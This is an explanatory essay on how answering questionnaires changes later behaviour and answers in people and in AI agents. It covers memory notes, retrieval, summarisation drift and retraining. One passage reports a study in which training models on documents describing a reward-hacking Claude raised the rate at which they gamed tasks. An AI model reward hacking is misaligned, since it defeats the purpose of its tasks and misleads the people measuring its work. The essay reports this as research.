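The measured effect depends on whether the analysis includes people who ignore the questionnaire. Suppose a blood service posts questions to 1,000 donors and 600 reply. The researcher can compare all 1,000 with the control group, or only the 600. The 600 are probably more conscientious donors who would have given more blood anyway, so comparing only them with the whole control group makes the questions look more effective than they are. Wilding and colleagues found seven studies that reported both analyses. The average effect size was 0.42 among people who completed the questions and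 0.08 among everyone assigned to receive them.

Most of the gap between 0.42 and 0.08 is probably due to selection. Some of it could be dilution, because the smaller figure includes people who threw the questionnaire away unread, and it can't have affected them. But dilution alone would explain the gap only if about a fifth of the people had answered. In three large blood-donation trials that Rodrigues and colleagues discuss, between half and four-fifths did.

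### The studies that are missing

Researchers can easily add a group that gets no questions to almost any study, and they may report the comparison only if the groups behave differently. Rodrigues and colleagues suspected that this had happened often, and small studies with small effects were scarcer in the published record than expected.

Reviewers can try to correct for missing studies with a method called trim and fill. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If there are too few on the side with small or negative effects, the method estimates how many are missing, adds that many invented results, and recalculates the average. Wood and colleagues added 18 studies, which lowered their average effect from 0.24 to 0.15. Wilding and colleagues added 20, which lowered theirs from 0.14 to 0.08. These corrections are rough. Small studies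 might have larger effects for another reason, such as more of them taking place in laboratories, and then the method would be adding studies when none were missing.

Preregistration is a better safeguard, because researchers who publish their plan before collecting data cannot later drop the comparison unnoticed. Only one of the 41 studies in the 2015 review had a preregistered plan. By 2020, Miles and colleagues could analyse six such studies, with 59,053 participants. The average effect in those six was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

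The strongest evidence against the effect comes from the six preregistered studies in the 2020 review, which included more than half of its participants and together show no effect. The review's overall average is still positive because the calculation assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, which gives small studies more weight than their sample sizes alone would.

However, the six studies may have been poorly suited to finding an effect. Two concerned drinking and one sexual behaviour, and questions about risky behaviour seem to have little effect on average. The largest, with 39,538 people, added a questionnaire to the letter announcing bowel-cancer screening. The questionnaires in that study and in another of the six, on organ donation, included items about how much people would regret not taking part. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.08 in studies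 with regret items, compared with 0.26 in studies without them, and suggest that people may find such questions manipulative. The results of the six studies also varied more than chance would explain, so it would not be quite right to conclude that none of them had an effect. The 22 studies with the lowest risk of bias in the 2020 review, most of them not preregistered, still averaged 0.07.

Rodrigues and colleagues concluded in 2015 that it was unclear whether the effect existed. Five years later, an overlapping team found a smaller average effect and called it "a genuine phenomenon albeit small and inconsistently found". That description is a little generous given the preregistered studies. A safer conclusion is that sending a health questionnaire to the general public changes behaviour, on average, by between zero and 0.1 standard deviations.

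### Reminders and longer questionnaires

Some of the apparent effect of asking questions may come from other things researchers did at the same time. Rodrigues and colleagues compare three large trials in which blood services sent questionnaires to donors. In a Canadian trial published in 2008, Godin and colleagues found that the questionnaire increased donations, and a small effect of 0.08 remained after a year. Godin's team found no effect in a second trial, published in 2010, and van Dongen and colleagues found none in the Netherlands in 2012.

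In the 2008 trial, people in the questionnaire group also received a thank-you note and reminders to return the form. Neither of the later trials used reminders. A letter from the blood service reminds people of blood donation even if it only asks them to return a form, and a thank-you note may encourage them to help again. These mailings, rather than the questions, may therefore explain part of the 2008 result.

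The reminders may also have mattered because they raised the return rate to 82%, compared with about 65% and 50% in the later trials, so more people answered the questions. Wilding and colleagues also point out that the donors in Godin's 2008 trial were experienced, while those in the 2010 trial were novices. Nobody can tell from these trials which difference mattered. To find out, a researcher would have to send the control group the same reminders and thanks with a questionnaire about something else.

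The reviews found no sign that asking more questions changes behaviour more, but the evidence is weak. Rodrigues and colleagues combined five trials that compared heavier measurement, such as a full assessment on top of a brief one or repeated assessments, with lighter measurement. The average difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.33, which includes both a sizeable benefit and a sizeable harm from extra measurement. Wilding and colleagues found no relation between the number of questions and the size of the effect. Wood and colleagues found none either, but most of their studies asked only one question about intentions or predictions, so the number varied little. Answering a longer questionnaire also differs from answering the same one every month, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of a year of repeated waves.

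### How a question might lead to an action

Researchers have proposed many explanations, which fall roughly into four families.

**Attitude accessibility.** Asking people whether they intend to buy a chocolate bar brings their opinion of it to mind, and opinions that come to mind easily have more influence on behaviour. The question should therefore make people more likely to buy a bar they like and less likely to buy one they dislike. Morwitz and Fitzsimons found this pattern in 2004 when they asked people about their intention to buy chocolate bars in general. Afterwards, people chose the brands they liked more often and the brands they disliked less often. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for long-lasting effects. Godin and colleagues found an effect on blood donation after a year, when an opinion brought to mind by a questionnaire is unlikely to still be in mind. Two later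 studies also found that people who had made a prediction did not have more accessible attitudes than people who hadn't.

**Simulation and fluency.** People have to imagine the action to answer the question. If it is easy to picture, they may conclude that they are likely to do it, and then do it. *When Questions Change Behavior* (Levav and Fitzsimons, 2006) reports three experiments that varied how easy the action was to imagine. They found that the question changed behaviour when imagining was relatively easy. For instance, people who dislike fatty food can picture avoiding it more easily than eating it, and a question about avoiding it had the larger effect.

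In 2007, Janiszewski and Chandon proposed a variant in which answering the question rehearses the later decision, so the decision feels easier when it comes and people mistake the ease for a wish to act. They asked one group about their intention to buy one new brand of ice cream, a second about two new brands, a third about ice cream in general, and a fourth nothing. Only the question about a single brand changed behaviour. This fits their account, because asking about two brands makes both choices easier and gives neither an advantage.

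**Cognitive dissonance.** A man who predicts that he will recycle remembers that he ought to, and also that he didn't last week. The mismatch is uncomfortable, and he can relieve the discomfort by recycling. If this explains the effect, it should be larger when the norm is strong and smaller when people can relieve the discomfort in another way. In one study, the effect was smaller among people who had first been given a chance to affirm their own worth, which is known to reduce dissonance. But people with a strong preference for consistency, who should feel the mismatch more, showed no larger effect than others.

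Wilding and colleagues describe an unpublished trial designed to separate dissonance from accessibility by offering some people £5 to fill in a questionnaire about bowel screening. The money gives them an obvious reason for filling it in, so they should feel less need to justify having done so by returning the screening kit. The kit was returned by 97.8% of people who received the questionnaire without an offer of payment, 94.3% of those offered £5, and 94.5% of a control group given an unrelated questionnaire. Dissonance predicts this pattern. But across the studies in Wood and colleagues' review, the effect was larger when participants were paid (0.36) than when they weren't (0.19), which is the opposite of what dissonance predicts. Neither result settles the question, because payments and the reasons for them differ.

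**Motivation.** Answering the question may activate an intention, which stays active until the person carries it out. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that the effect will not fade with time. Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir (2012) found that the effect of an intention question persisted when they lengthened the delay before a choice, while the effect of an attitude question did not. After people made the choice, thoughts related to the intention became less accessible, as expected if the choice had fulfilled it.

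### Why two reviews reach different verdicts

Wood and colleagues and Spangenberg and colleagues both tried to test the explanations against the whole literature, and came to rather different conclusions:

| Explanation | Wood and colleagues | Predictions supported in Spangenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude accessibility | Weak association, which disappeared when they controlled for other features of the studies | 2 of 8 |
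| Simulation and fluency | Smaller effects for actions that were easier to imagine, contrary to the prediction | 2 of 7 |
| Dissonance and other pressures for consistency | No association | 7 of 12 |
| Motivation | Not tested as a separate explanation | 5 of 10 |

The methods account for much of the difference. Hardly any of the original studies had measured what participants thought or felt, so Wood and colleagues estimated it. For dissonance, they rated how uncomfortable each study's participants would probably have felt if they had failed to act as they predicted, and found that studies with higher ratings did not have larger effects. But the ratings were guesses made from descriptions of the experiments, and poor guesses would hide a real association.

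Spangenberg and colleagues worked out what each explanation implies about how the effect varies with observable features of a study, such as the wording of the question or the delay before the action, and counted how many of these implications held. The consistency explanations did best. For example, asking people to predict their behaviour had larger effects than asking about their intentions, and effects were larger when failing to act had negative psychological or social consequences.

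The scores are less decisive than they look, and Spangenberg and colleagues call them only a rough indicator. Two of the five points for motivation come from predictions of no difference, one of which was that the effect wouldn't fade with time. The average correlation fell from .191 with no delay to .119 after more than six months, but the overall test was not significant, so they counted the prediction as supported. Wood and colleagues treated the delay as a continuous variable and found a significant decline. On their analysis, motivation would lose the point and its three rivals would gain one.

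The larger effect of asking for predictions rather than intentions is also less informative than it seems. Wood and colleagues found the same difference (0.29 against 0.12), but all of their intention studies took place in the field and most had a long delay, and both features are associated with smaller effects. Spangenberg and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their method could not correct for this kind of overlap. Spangenberg also helped to propose the dissonance explanation in 1999, which may matter because the scoring required many judgements about what each rival theory implies.

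Wilding and colleagues later reanalysed Wood's data with a different statistical procedure and found a role for dissonance. On average, studies with higher ratings of discomfort had *smaller* effects. Harder actions showed larger effects only where the ratings were at their maximum, as if extreme discomfort made people treat difficulty as a challenge. This might be true, but searching a large table of moderators can produce such patterns by chance, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

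All four explanations predict a larger effect when the question closely matches the action, for example when both concern the same brand on the same day. Neither of the two reviews found this across studies, although Janiszewski and Chandon had found something like it in their ice-cream experiment. The evidence so far doesn't single out any explanation, and there may not be a single one, since an effect on a choice made a minute later need not have the same cause as an effect on blood donation a year later.

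### Which actions change

The reviewers can say more about when the effect occurs than about why. In Wood and colleagues' analysis, it was larger for actions that other people would approve of, even after they controlled for the other features of the studies. The average effect size was 0.34 for consumer behaviour, 0.29 for health and 0.19 for helping others, but −0.05 for risky or undesirable behaviour, which was not significantly different from zero.

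Surveys of teenagers might encourage the risky behaviour they ask about. Some experimenters have found that asking students about vices such as drinking or skipping class made them do more of these things, perhaps because the question reminded them of an attraction they would not admit to. The near-zero average for risky behaviour suggests that this does not usually happen. But results varied more across the 18 tests of risky behaviour than in any other group, so the average may combine increases in some studies with decreases in others. Wilding and colleagues analysed healthy and unhealthy actions separately. Questions increased healthy actions by 0.17, while the average effect on unhealthy ones was −0.07, which was borderline significant.

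Ease also matters, though perhaps only for very easy actions. Wood and colleagues rated the difficulty of each action from 1 to 5 and found a medium effect for the easiest actions and a small effect at every other level. In the health trials, the average effect was largest for flossing, at 0.50, compared with 0.21 for physical activity, 0.04 for attending screening and 0.03 for drinking. The flossing figure comes from only two or three small studies, depending on the review, and none of them is recent. Spangenberg and colleagues found no relation between effort and effect size, so the role of difficulty is less certain than that of desirability.

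Students showed larger average effects than other people in all four reviews that made the comparison. In Wood and colleagues' analysis, for example, the average was 0.31 for students and 0.12 for others, and in Miles and colleagues' it was 0.14 and 0.05. Findings on prior experience with the action are contradictory. Morwitz and colleagues found the larger effect among people who had never owned a computer, while Godin's blood-donation trials found it among experienced donors and not novices.

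Most people would approve of telling a customer about a fault he has not noticed, and it takes only a sentence. If the retailer had human staff answering its complaints, item 7 could plausibly produce a small question-behaviour effect. Going by the health trials, the retailer should expect disclosures to rise only from about 50 in every 100 cases to about 53.

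## What an AI agent keeps from one assessment to the next

A shop assistant who answers item 7 in January can remember it in February without notes, but a reset language model keeps nothing from the earlier assessment. Inside the system, one assessment can affect a later one in three ways: the transcript may still be in the context, a memory store may hold notes about it, or training may have changed the weights. How the retailer runs the agent determines which of these are possible.

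| How the agent runs | What can carry January's assessment into February |
|---|---|
| New session each month, no memory store | Nothing, unless someone retrains the model |
| One conversation that continues all year | The transcript, until the software drops or summarises it |
| New sessions with a memory store | Any notes that the agent or its software saved |
| The retailer or the provider retrains the model on its logs | Altered weights |
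| The provider trains new versions on web text | Altered weights, if the text includes accounts of the questionnaire |

A deployment can combine several of these. (The retailer might also rewrite the agent's instructions after seeing the January scores. That would be an effect of the assessment too, but it would come about through the retailer's staff.)

### The transcript

The simplest case is a single conversation that continues from one assessment to the next. In January the model receives the questionnaire and produces 20 ratings. Both stay in the conversation, so when the February questionnaire arrives, the model's context still includes January's questions and answers. They don't have to be saved separately or retrieved by a search that could miss them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes text kept in the context as the most straightforward form of memory.

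But the context has a limited length, and every complaint adds to it. When the conversation no longer fits, the software has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summarising. At that pace, January's ratings would probably be lost or reduced to a phrase by February. For monthly assessments, then, the transcript matters mainly in systems that store old sessions and replay them in full.

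Even when earlier sessions are replayed in full, a model may not use the information in them. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks in which an agent needed facts from earlier sessions, such as a refund agreed with a customer, to send the right command to other software. The agent had complete transcripts of those sessions in its context, but in up to half of the tasks that required several facts, it did not use every one.

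### Whether the agent writes a note

If each assessment starts a new session and the agent isn't retrained in between, only notes can carry anything over. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what personal agents choose to write down. The researchers ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the first chat of each task, a user made a doubtful claim over five turns, for example that throwing belongings away is never right. The researchers then wiped the conversation, keeping only the agent's own notes, and opened a new chat with three neutral questions, such as a request for a guide to clearing a cluttered room.

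The agents saved the claim in 10% to 73% of runs, depending on the model and the framework. They saved it much more often when the user presented it as a method for future tasks (57% of runs under Hermes-Agent and 77% under OpenClaw) than when the user presented it as a personal opinion (23% and 7%).

Ratings on a value questionnaire are more like opinions than methods, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what the retailer's agent would do. This is a guess, because the agents in these tasks were given claims by users rather than questionnaires about themselves. The retailer could also accidentally raise the rate. Agents that agreed to remember or apply a claim wrote it down in 69% of runs, so an assessment that began "Please keep these principles in mind" might well end up in the notes.

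Agents that had saved a claim relied on it in their later answers in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when they had saved nothing. The second figure isn't zero because a model can accept such a claim without any memory of it. The agents chose what to save, so this isn't a randomised comparison, and a model that accepts claims easily might both save more of them and accept more of them without any memory of them. But the gap was still 25 points among runs of the same model in the same framework.

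Mao and colleagues also gave one model a strong instruction not to save the claim. Under Hermes-Agent, this cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If saving the claim affects reliance as much as it usually does, the drop in saved claims would account for only two or three of those six percentage points. The agent also gave the claim less authority in the notes it still wrote, which may explain some of the rest.

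### What happens to the wording

An agent's notes often differ from what the user said. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as fact, and in 25% it left out whose claim it was. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* similarly found that memory systems often store personal preferences as general instructions. In small constructed tests, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products turned tentative remarks into flat statements, while a store that kept the original wording did not.

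For the retailer, losing the source could matter as much as losing the number. A complete record of January's answer would be something like "In a questionnaire on 1 January, I rated the statement about telling customers of faults 3 out of 5." If the software shortens this to "Customers should hear about faults", the note turns a neutral rating into a rule and omits that it came from a test. The agent would then be less likely to recognise it as an old questionnaire answer, and perhaps more likely to apply it to a complaint.

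The wording can keep changing after the note is saved. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* illustrates this with a preference that gets stronger as the note is rewritten, but reports no data on how often this happens. Its theorem states that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then T rewrites add at most Tε, and checking the notes against the original log every N rewrites keeps the error to roughly Nε. These are upper limits, and the theorem doesn't show that the errors all go in one direction. If they don't, some will cancel out.

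Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and counted how many had changed an event's status between planned, uncertain and realised. When Google's Gemma model wrote the memories, the share rose from 15.8% at the first extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round. With the Qwen model, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. In one case, a single write turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into a statement that she was building it.

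Liu and Zhao call these trends descriptive because the set of memories and the model's settings also differed between rounds. Turning "hopes to" into "does" also differs from turning a mild preference into a strong one. The data give good reason to expect that a note rewritten many times will lose its qualifications, but they don't show whether a rating of 3 would drift towards 5, towards 1 or in no consistent direction.

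Rewriting can also make notes less useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 distil lessons from puzzles and keep revising them. They tested it on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory in at least one of ten attempts. Its average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of revision and 38.5% after ten. In a related test on 19 puzzles, distilling all the solutions in one go did no harm, so the repeated revision probably caused the decline, rather than the solutions. Agents that kept the raw records generally did at least as well as those that kept lessons. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) explains that keeping the originals should help because a system can then recover details that a summary left out, whereas without them each round of summarising adds to the loss.

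### Whether the agent finds the note and uses it

A stored note has no effect until something puts it into the context. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write this step as

m = Retrieve(M, o)

where M is the whole store, o is what the agent has just received, and m is the part of the store that goes into the context. A common method converts each note, and the incoming text, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the incoming text.

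The records the agent retrieves therefore depend on the occasion. In February, o repeats January's questionnaire word for word, so the January record should be a very close match. In March, o is a complaint about a scratched table, and the match is much weaker. This suggests that an agent with a searchable store will retrieve old assessments mainly during new assessments, where they can change its ratings, and less often during its ordinary work.

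Some software instead inserts notes automatically. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined several memory systems in *Delivered, Not Used*. One of them, TencentDB Agent Memory, adds a block of general working principles to every call to the model. If a sentence about disclosing faults got into such a block, the agent would have it in context for every complaint.

Xu and colleagues then looked at whether agents use their memories. They recorded 8,000 runs in which an agent with one of three memory systems tried to repair faulty software, and had a language model judge whether each memory had influenced the agent's actions. Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system. In about half of the cases where an agent did act on a memory, it first did so some steps after receiving it, so checking only the next step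 would have missed much of the influence.

Mishra and Mishra found that agents also neglect facts they need. In some of their tasks, a fact changed between sessions, such as a customer's address. The search brought the correct new value into the context in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. In some of the other 25, the agent may have used its memory but acted on the old value, because the searches tended to return old and new values together without marking which was current. Similarly, after a year, a search for item 7 could return both a 3 from January and a 4 from June.

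Other results show much heavier reliance on memory. When Liu and Zhao gave three models a distorted memory in place of a correct one, the rate of wrong answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. The difference probably comes from how much the task depends on the memory. A programming agent can read the code in front of it, but a model asked about a past event has only the memory to use. The retailer's questionnaire falls between the two, since January's ratings are highly relevant in February but the agent can answer without them.

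### Changed weights

Through training, an assessment can affect later ones even when the agent has no stored text from it. If the provider trains the next version of the model on January's conversations, including the questionnaire, the new version could rate item 7 differently in a fresh session with an empty memory store. Training on articles that describe the questionnaire might have the same effect.

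In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about a behaviour changes how the model behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. Working with the AI company Anthropic, the researchers generated two sets of documents about its model Claude. One set described a fictional Claude that often hacks its rewards, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. They trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks on which they could score well by cheating.

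In a model labelled XL, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set or fell to 2.9% after the second. However, one of the other models showed no increase after the first set, and another showed no decrease after the second.

This shows that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour by changing its weights. But the effects became much weaker when the researchers followed the documents with realistic versions of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers also used an enormous amount of text, and most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. If a transcript of the retailer's 20 items runs to 1,000 tokens, a year of assessments comes to 12,000, or about one five-thousandth as much. Hu and colleagues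 present the work as preliminary, and it doesn't establish how little text would be enough. Still, one retailer's questionnaires seem unlikely to change a model noticeably this way, though a famous test discussed in thousands of documents might.

An effect in the weights would be harder to isolate than one in the notes. Deleting the memory store wouldn't remove it. If an engineer forked the agent after the training, both copies would have the altered weights, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. But weights change only when someone trains the model and installs the new version, so the effect should appear as a jump between two versions rather than a steady climb within one.

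### How this differs from a respondent's memory

A database can keep an exact copy of a survey answer for a year, which a person's memory can't do. The agent's December context could include every rating since January, in the original words and with dates, or a summary that has been revised dozens of times. This depends largely on the retailer's choice of software, so AI agents don't all forget at the same rate.

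An engineer can also delete an agent's records, which nobody can do with a survey respondent's memory. Asking the agent to delete them is less reliable. In another part of their study, Mao and colleagues had the user spend two turns telling the agent to correct or delete the saved claim. The agent then relied on the claim less, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in its notes. Anyone who needs a clean comparison should delete the files directly, along with any summaries the software made from them.

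People and agents also differ in what happens between assessments. After a survey about food poisoning, a respondent may look up campylobacter, mention it to his wife, or wonder whether he answered sensibly. An agent with no task running does none of this, but some systems process memories in the background. Hermes-Agent has a curator that rewrites entries in its user profile and memory, and TencentDB Agent Memory creates and revises memories on timers after each task. In such systems, January's note could change several times before February even if no customer complained and nobody asked the agent anything.

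### Whether exposure grows with repetition

In human panels, much of the conditioning often occurs between the first and second waves. An agent with stored notes could keep changing after its second assessment, because each assessment may add a record that the agent can retrieve in later ones.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the agent saves one record of each assessment, and at each new assessment it retrieves every earlier record independently with probability 0.2. At assessment number t there are t − 1 earlier records. The chance that it retrieves none of them is 0.8 multiplied by itself t − 1 times, so

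P(at least one earlier record in context) = 1 − 0.8^(t − 1)

This is 20% at the second assessment, 49% at the fourth and 91% at the twelfth. Even here, the largest single increase is the first, from 0 to 20%, but most of the growth comes later.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each record is retrieved independently. Notes about identical questionnaires are nearly identical themselves, so a search that finds one will tend to find the others. If the agent always retrieves all of them or none, the chance of retrieving at least one stays at 20% all year. In an intermediate case, the agent searches its memory in only a quarter of assessments, but then finds each record with probability 0.8. Each record still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance of retrieving at least one never exceeds 25%.

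| How retrieval works (invented figures) | 2nd assessment | 4th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each record independently, with probability 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 91% |
| The same, but the store keeps only the three latest records | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, but a record's chance halves with each further month | 20% | 32% | 35% |
| The agent searches in a quarter of assessments, then finds each record with probability 0.8 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
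| All records together or none, or new ratings overwrite old ones | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A limit on the whole store can have a larger effect than a limit on assessment records. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) points out that an agent with limited memory has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. If the retailer's agent writes a note on each of 30 complaints a month and keeps only its 20 latest notes, January's assessment is gone by February, and the chance is zero all year. A store that favours repeated material might instead drop the complaints and keep the questionnaires.

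The probability of 0.2 may also be far too low. A record of the same questionnaire should be a close match, and if it is, the figure might be nearer 0.8. The chance of retrieving at least one record would then be 80% at the second assessment and 96% at the third, so exposure would level off almost at once, as human panel conditioning often does. A steady climb over twelve months is therefore not a reliable sign of reactivity in an agent, since reactivity could also appear as an early jump.

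The number of old records an agent reads also doesn't measure their effect, since eleven may influence it no more than one does. Mao and colleagues found a slight sign that repetition matters. When the user spread the claim over several turns instead of making it all at once, the agents saved it about as often, but their later reliance on it was up to four points higher. However, the repetition was within a single chat and involved a user's claim rather than the agent's own ratings.

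The retailer can replace the invented 0.2 with a measured figure, because its software can log which notes enter the context at each assessment.

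## Whether answering a question settles an opinion

The retailer could use a log of retrieved notes to see how often its agent reads old ratings, but not how those ratings affect new ones. A popular proposal about people is that a question makes them think, which leaves them with a firmer opinion.

### How a question could form an opinion

Many people have no opinion on a survey topic until someone asks for one, so at a first interview they put one together from whatever comes to mind. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith argued in 2009 that the question then leads some of them to think it over, discuss it at home or pay more attention to the news, and that by the next wave they have a considered view. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) explain in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* that this "cognitive stimulus hypothesis" predicts later answers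 will be more consistent and will better reflect people's underlying attitudes. "Don't know" answers should also become rarer.

Jagodzinski, Kühnel and Schmidt (1987) called the rise in consistency the "Socratic effect", after the philosopher who questioned people until they noticed that their beliefs conflicted. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in January that the country should build far more houses, and two minutes later that nobody should build on any field near a village. Afterwards she notices that the two views conflict. In June she still wants more houses, but now accepts that some of those fields will have to be built on.

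A more detailed account treats memory as a network that links a subject, such as a politician, to what a person knows and feels about it. Each question about the politician activates his place in the network and the feelings linked to it. This makes the attitude more accessible, so the respondent answers faster. She may also store an overall verdict ("I don't trust him") and report it at the next wave without working it out again. Repeated activation should also make the attitude more consistent, because recalling one belief brings to mind others that agree with it, while she explains away or neglects beliefs that don't fit. As the beliefs on one side come to count for more, the attitude becomes more extreme in that direction.

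The account also implies that the effect should be largest among people who had barely thought about the politician, and between the first wave and the second. Someone whose opinion of him is already quick, coherent and strong should change little when asked again.

### Remembering the old answer

A respondent may also give the same answer twice because she remembers it and doesn't want to seem fickle, or wants to finish the questionnaire. Survey researchers call it "freezing" when people repeat an old answer without considering whether it still holds. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tested whether members of a German panel remembered their answers from an earlier wave to questions about beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, and found that some did.

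People can often reproduce an answer without remembering it, by working it out again or guessing. In one web survey, 60% of respondents correctly reproduced an answer they had given about 20 minutes earlier, but the researchers attributed only an estimated 17% to memory.

Reflection and recall both make answers more alike from wave to wave, so a rise in stability doesn't show which one occurred. If the woman has thought about housing, however, her two answers should come to fit together, and she should express much the same view when the interviewer words the question differently. If she has only remembered her answers, she will repeat the conflicting pair in June and may answer a reworded question differently. Recall can also hide a change of opinion, as it would if an estate went up behind her house in April and turned her against building, but she repeated her January answer in June.

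### What the panels show

Some of the older evidence suggests that answering questions settles opinions by making people reflect. Sturgis and colleagues found that attitudes became more stable and more consistent with one another over the first ten waves of the British Household Panel Study. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, which uses the same panel, notes that conditioning seems to have little effect on average answers. It could still make people's political beliefs look more consistent, which a comparison of averages would miss. However, Sturgis and colleagues did not compare the panel with a fresh sample, so they could not separate the effect of repeated interviews from anything else that made opinions firmer over those years.

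The German Longitudinal Election Study interviewed one group six times before the 2009 federal election and questioned separate samples of voters over the same period. Panel members became less likely to say that they didn't know which party they would vote for, and the drop was larger than among voters in general. The drop was smaller for people who had answered the question quickly at the start and for those who already had strong views of the parties, which fits the idea that weak attitudes have more room to strengthen. But the initial consistency of people's views of the candidates made no clear difference, and people may name a party to an interviewer without having settled on one.

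Pennay and colleagues found much less support in Australia. They followed 1,333 members of an online panel who answered a survey on social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021. To test whether the answers came to match the underlying attitudes better, they took five pairs of related questions and estimated how much of the variation in the answers a common factor could explain. One pair asked about pride in the Australian way of life and a sense of belonging. If people had been reflecting on the questions, this share should have risen. It rose for two pairs, fell for one and did not change significantly for the other two.

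They also correlated each year's answers with the next year's. If people improvise their first answers but not their later ones, the answers from 2018 should predict those from 2019 less well than the answers from 2020 predict those from 2021. Across 28 individual questions, the correlation tended to rise over time for 15 and fall for 13, but only two of the rises and three of the falls were significant.

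This is a reasonable test of the hypothesis, but it could have missed an effect. The pandemic arrived between the second and third waves and may have unsettled opinions that would otherwise have become firmer. Online panels also don't usually tell members that questions will be repeated, and Pennay and colleagues suggest that people reflect less when they don't expect another interview.

Pennay and colleagues also looked for freezing. On average, people gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of the 28 questions. People could do this without remembering their earlier answers. If a person repeats last year's answer with probability q, independently each time, the probability of four identical answers is q³. Setting q³ equal to 10.7/28 gives a q of about 0.73, which people with fairly stable opinions could easily reach.

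The evidence on whether panel experience makes "don't know" answers rarer is mixed. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) found that novices said "don't know" significantly more often than experienced respondents. Among respondents who gave an opinion, however, experience made no systematic difference to which opinion they gave. Pennay and colleagues cite a study of a German panel by Kraemer and colleagues, in which "don't know" answers did not become rarer with experience. This matters for research that uses panels to study social change because, as *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) points out, the interviews themselves may prompt reflection that changes attitudes.

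Researchers have also disagreed about whether expressing an attitude repeatedly makes it more extreme. Powell and Fazio (1984) reported that it did not. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) thought it should, and objected that the earlier paper had not published the averages behind its claim. Powell and Fazio had also analysed four sets of issues separately, which could have made a modest effect harder to detect.

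The Australian data suggest that repeated questioning doesn't always push people to the ends of a scale. On the 24 questions with five answer options, the answer people most often repeated in all four years was the second option, moderate agreement. On average, they gave it every year on 3.8 questions, compared with 1.2 for the first option and 0.7 for the fifth. Some people may have moved towards the ends of the scale on other questions, but many moderate opinions stayed the same across the four years.

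### One answer's pull on the next

Answers can also affect one another within a single interview. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When Clinton came first, 50% said yes for him and 60% for Gore. When Gore came first, 68% said yes for him and 57% for Clinton. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first but 3 points when each came second, as if people had adjusted their second answer towards their first.

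Armstrong's experiment with fixed first answers looked for a similar pull in 22 language models. It used 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes/no questions about each. The measure is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question:

log-odds = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

The coupling between two questions is the change in this number when the first answer changes from "No" to "Yes":

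coupling = log-odds after a first "Yes" − log-odds after a first "No"

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Is chess physically demanding?" with probability 0.60 after answering "No" to "Is chess a sport?", and with probability 0.75 after answering "Yes". The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, and the coupling is their difference, 0.69. A positive coupling means that a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second more likely.

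In the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, 63% to 93% of the pairs had a positive coupling. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, the share ranged from 12% to 100%, and only four of these models had a majority of positive couplings. In the other 15, a first "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" less likely.

A negative coupling can be coherent. Someone who has just called chess a sport may be less willing to call it "mainly a hobby". A Socratic effect could therefore produce negative couplings as well as positive ones, and the percentages alone don't show whether the answers were consistent with each other. But coherence cannot explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, because they changed with the system prompt while the questions and the logical relations between them stayed the same. When the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the public in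 a survey, 12% of its pairs had a positive coupling, compared with 81% when the prompt told it to be a helpful assistant.

The models' internal activity also gives little evidence that they form a view of the subject. Armstrong found a single direction in each model's activity that was shared across topics, and removing it left at most 17% of the coupling. The sign of the coupling depended mainly on how this signal affected the answer to the second question, and hardly at all on how strongly the first answer had produced it. The signal looks more like a general record of having said "Yes" or "No" than a firmer opinion about chess.

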